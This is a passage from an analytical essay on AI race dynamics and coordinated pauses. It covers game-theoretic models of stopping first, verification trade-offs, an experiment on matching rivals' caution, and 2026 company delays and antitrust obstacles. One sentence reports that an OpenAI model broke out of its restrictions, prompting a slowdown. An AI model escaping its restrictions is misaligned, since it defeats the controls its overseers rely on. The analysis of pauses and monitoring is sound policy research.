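Whether such a level exists depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose later work Katzke and Futerman also draw on, point to two features. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is used throughout the economy and armed forces, a closer look exposes more. AI in general has both problems, and Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail.

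They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from most civilian AI and, until it succeeds, to have little connection with the rest of the economy. States could also keep the computers that train it separate from those that run military AI. Because a race would be so dangerous, states should be willing to risk exposing some secrets to prevent one.

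This fits a dedicated state project better than the present race between companies. The model that Anthropic delayed is the next version of Claude, a commercial product, so an inspector checking on the delay could also see product plans and research methods that rivals would want. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

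In Fudenberg and Koh's race, limiting inspection limits ω, so a developer needs more trust to stop first. In the second calibration used earlier (r = 0.3, λ = 0.6), it needs 27 per cent trust if detection is instant. If protecting secrets means that a stop takes six months on average to confirm, it needs 43 per cent, and if confirmation takes a year on average, it needs 58 per cent. These figures don't include harm from leaked secrets. A leak could help a rival advance, or show it that the leader is within reach, which may make it hurry, as a safety warning can.

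Katzke and Futerman reply that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0 (if their table is read in the order that fits their text). Cooperating is then the better choice if the chance that the other state will cooperate is above one ninth. They add that two states that knew each other to be rational would have no reason to defect, so inspection might mainly serve to establish trust at the start.

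Fudenberg and Koh's results count against this last step, because developers that know each other to be rational can still race forever if detection is slow. Katzke and Futerman's own example also has an equilibrium in which both states defect.

### Whether people match a rival's caution

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, mentioned earlier, also gives some evidence on how people respond to a rival's choices. In each round, safe development moved a participant's company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

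Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and the two shared it if they tied. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that participant had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60 per cent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance.

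Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a participant's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 of the participants' decisions. The strongest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For someone in an average race position whose own last move was safe, the two fullest versions of the analysis gave coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64, which means the odds of an unsafe choice were 84 to 90 per cent higher after an unsafe move by the rival. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 per cent.

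The same pattern implies that an unsafe reply was less likely after a rival's safe move, which is encouraging for a developer that hopes others will follow its stop. But the result is less secure than the coefficient suggests. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance gave a coefficient of only 0.28, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). On that estimate, the chance of an unsafe reply would rise from 50 to 57 per cent after a rival's unsafe move. This analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the larger figure may reflect pairs' settled habits rather than responses to the latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects, because each choice depends on everything that came before it in the race.

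The experiment also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's race because the risk was private. A reckless rival could beat a careful participant but could not destroy their earnings. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two participants who always play safe tie and get 59 each. If one of them plays a single unsafe round and the other doesn't react, the one who deviated has a 10 per cent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99.

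These incentives are closer to those of the competitive phase, in which a developer wants to keep going after its rival has stopped, than to those of the coordination phase. It is a hopeful sign that people matched caution even with these incentives, though they may have feared retaliation in the next round. People might follow more readily if continuing to race also endangered them.

The experiment did not test the effect of slow detection, because participants saw their rival's choice after every round. It also does not show how much trust people need, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary the chance of meeting a rival that would never play safe. Participants could not stop, because even safe development moved them forward at two thirds of the unsafe speed.

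In a closer test, the disaster would affect all participants, and each could choose to stop. The experimenters would delay news of each stop by a known number of rounds and tell participants how likely they were to face an automated rival that never stopped. They could then check Fudenberg and Koh's least intuitive result, that when trust is low, faster news can lead people to break an agreement to stop together.

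### What AI companies did in 2026

The pauses in 2026 show what kinds of halt companies are willing to make, but none of them measures ω or p. They became public through announcements and press reports, so they don't show how quickly a rival would have noticed a silent halt. None of them clearly tested whether a rival would halt in response.

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A promise to pause whatever rivals do is, in effect, a promise to stop first. Rivals now have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop first, but they learn little from the withdrawal about whether Anthropic is rational in Fudenberg and Koh's sense. Both a never-stopping type and a rational developer that didn't expect anyone to follow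 would withdraw such a promise.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested another motive for refusing to stop alone. A company might think AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company leads and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. It would then believe that stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot represent this motive, because its hazard is the same whoever leads. If several companies each believe they are the most careful, none will want to stop first, even if all of them would accept a joint stop.

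In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. This is partly a transparency problem, since a company can't rely on a shared slowdown that nobody can check.

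Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A day after that report, Amodei published his call to slow down. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Rivals can evidently answer a statement within hours. But agreeing in public is much easier than halting a training run, and Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

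When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, OpenAI again responded with an essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed shared safety standards. Lotz's report on the two companies' essays mentions no new delay at OpenAI. A company might need weeks to decide on a delay, so the lack of one on the first day is weak evidence that rivals won't follow.

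OpenAI had slowed down two or three months before Anthropic delayed, but the companies' stated reasons suggest that Anthropic was not following OpenAI's example. OpenAI slowed down after one of its models broke out of its restrictions, while Amodei said that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard and was not reacting to any incident. The commenter who gave the 80 and 60 per cent figures also mentioned OpenAI's slowdown when explaining why Anthropic might have felt able to delay. If that is right, Anthropic may have delayed because it had less to lose by waiting, rather than to match OpenAI's slowdown.

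### How far Anthropic's delay resembles stopping first

Anthropic's delay of its next Claude model looks in some respects like stopping before its rivals. The company acted alone and in public, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that it wants other AI companies to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

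In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that stops first stays stopped, which is why following is worthwhile for a rival. By contrast, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. So the length of the delay depends on Anthropic's own work, not on whether a rival joins in. A rival that halted in December would have no assurance that Anthropic would still be halted in February.

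The delay also stops only part of the work, since research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, therefore estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that continuing to do this as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

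Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind.

If these estimates are right, a monitor that looked only for large training runs would report a halt while frontier capabilities kept advancing. It would also have to track smaller experiments and the research that AI systems do themselves, which is harder to see from outside and more sensitive to reveal.

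The original calibration (r = 0.1, λ = 1) gives a rough idea of how much a developer risks by halting completely for different periods and then racing again, if no rival ever responds.

| What the developer does | Value | Loss compared with racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever | 1.18 | None |
| Halts for three days | 1.17 | 0.4% |
| Halts for six weeks | 1.11 | 5% |
| Halts permanently | 0.74 | 37% |

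The delay is a moderate sacrifice if it really sets Anthropic back six weeks, but if it sets Anthropic back only a few days, almost any developer could accept it, including one that would never stop for good. Kydd's work on reassurance between states suggests that rivals should give such a signal little weight. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic is rational. If a company that would never stop would make this kind of delay 90 per cent as often as a rational one, the delay should raise the rival's estimate only to 53 per cent.

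Lifland's proposal is much closer to stopping first. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The pause would be a trial halt, which is possible because stopping is reversible.

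Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He and Lifland therefore seem to disagree about how China would respond to a halt, which is a disagreement about trust. They also disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so he sees little hope in a slowdown that China doesn't join.

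### Obstacles to stopping together

Companies could avoid the risk of going first by agreeing on a date, but competition law may prevent them. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

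Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

Competition law mainly targets agreements, and a company that independently copies a rival's public decision is usually on safer ground. The law should therefore be a bigger obstacle to stopping together than to stopping first. But the subscribers treat public statements as part of the alleged agreement. If a court accepted that, companies might hesitate to announce a halt or call on others to join. Rivals would then take longer to learn of a halt, and stopping first would become harder too.

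Governments can make agreements that companies can't, but the United States and China have published few details of theirs. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries could also use such a hotline to announce a halt, though that is not its stated purpose.

In November, the US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

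To stop together, developers need to know when to stop and what counts as stopping. The reported understandings between the United States and China specify neither.
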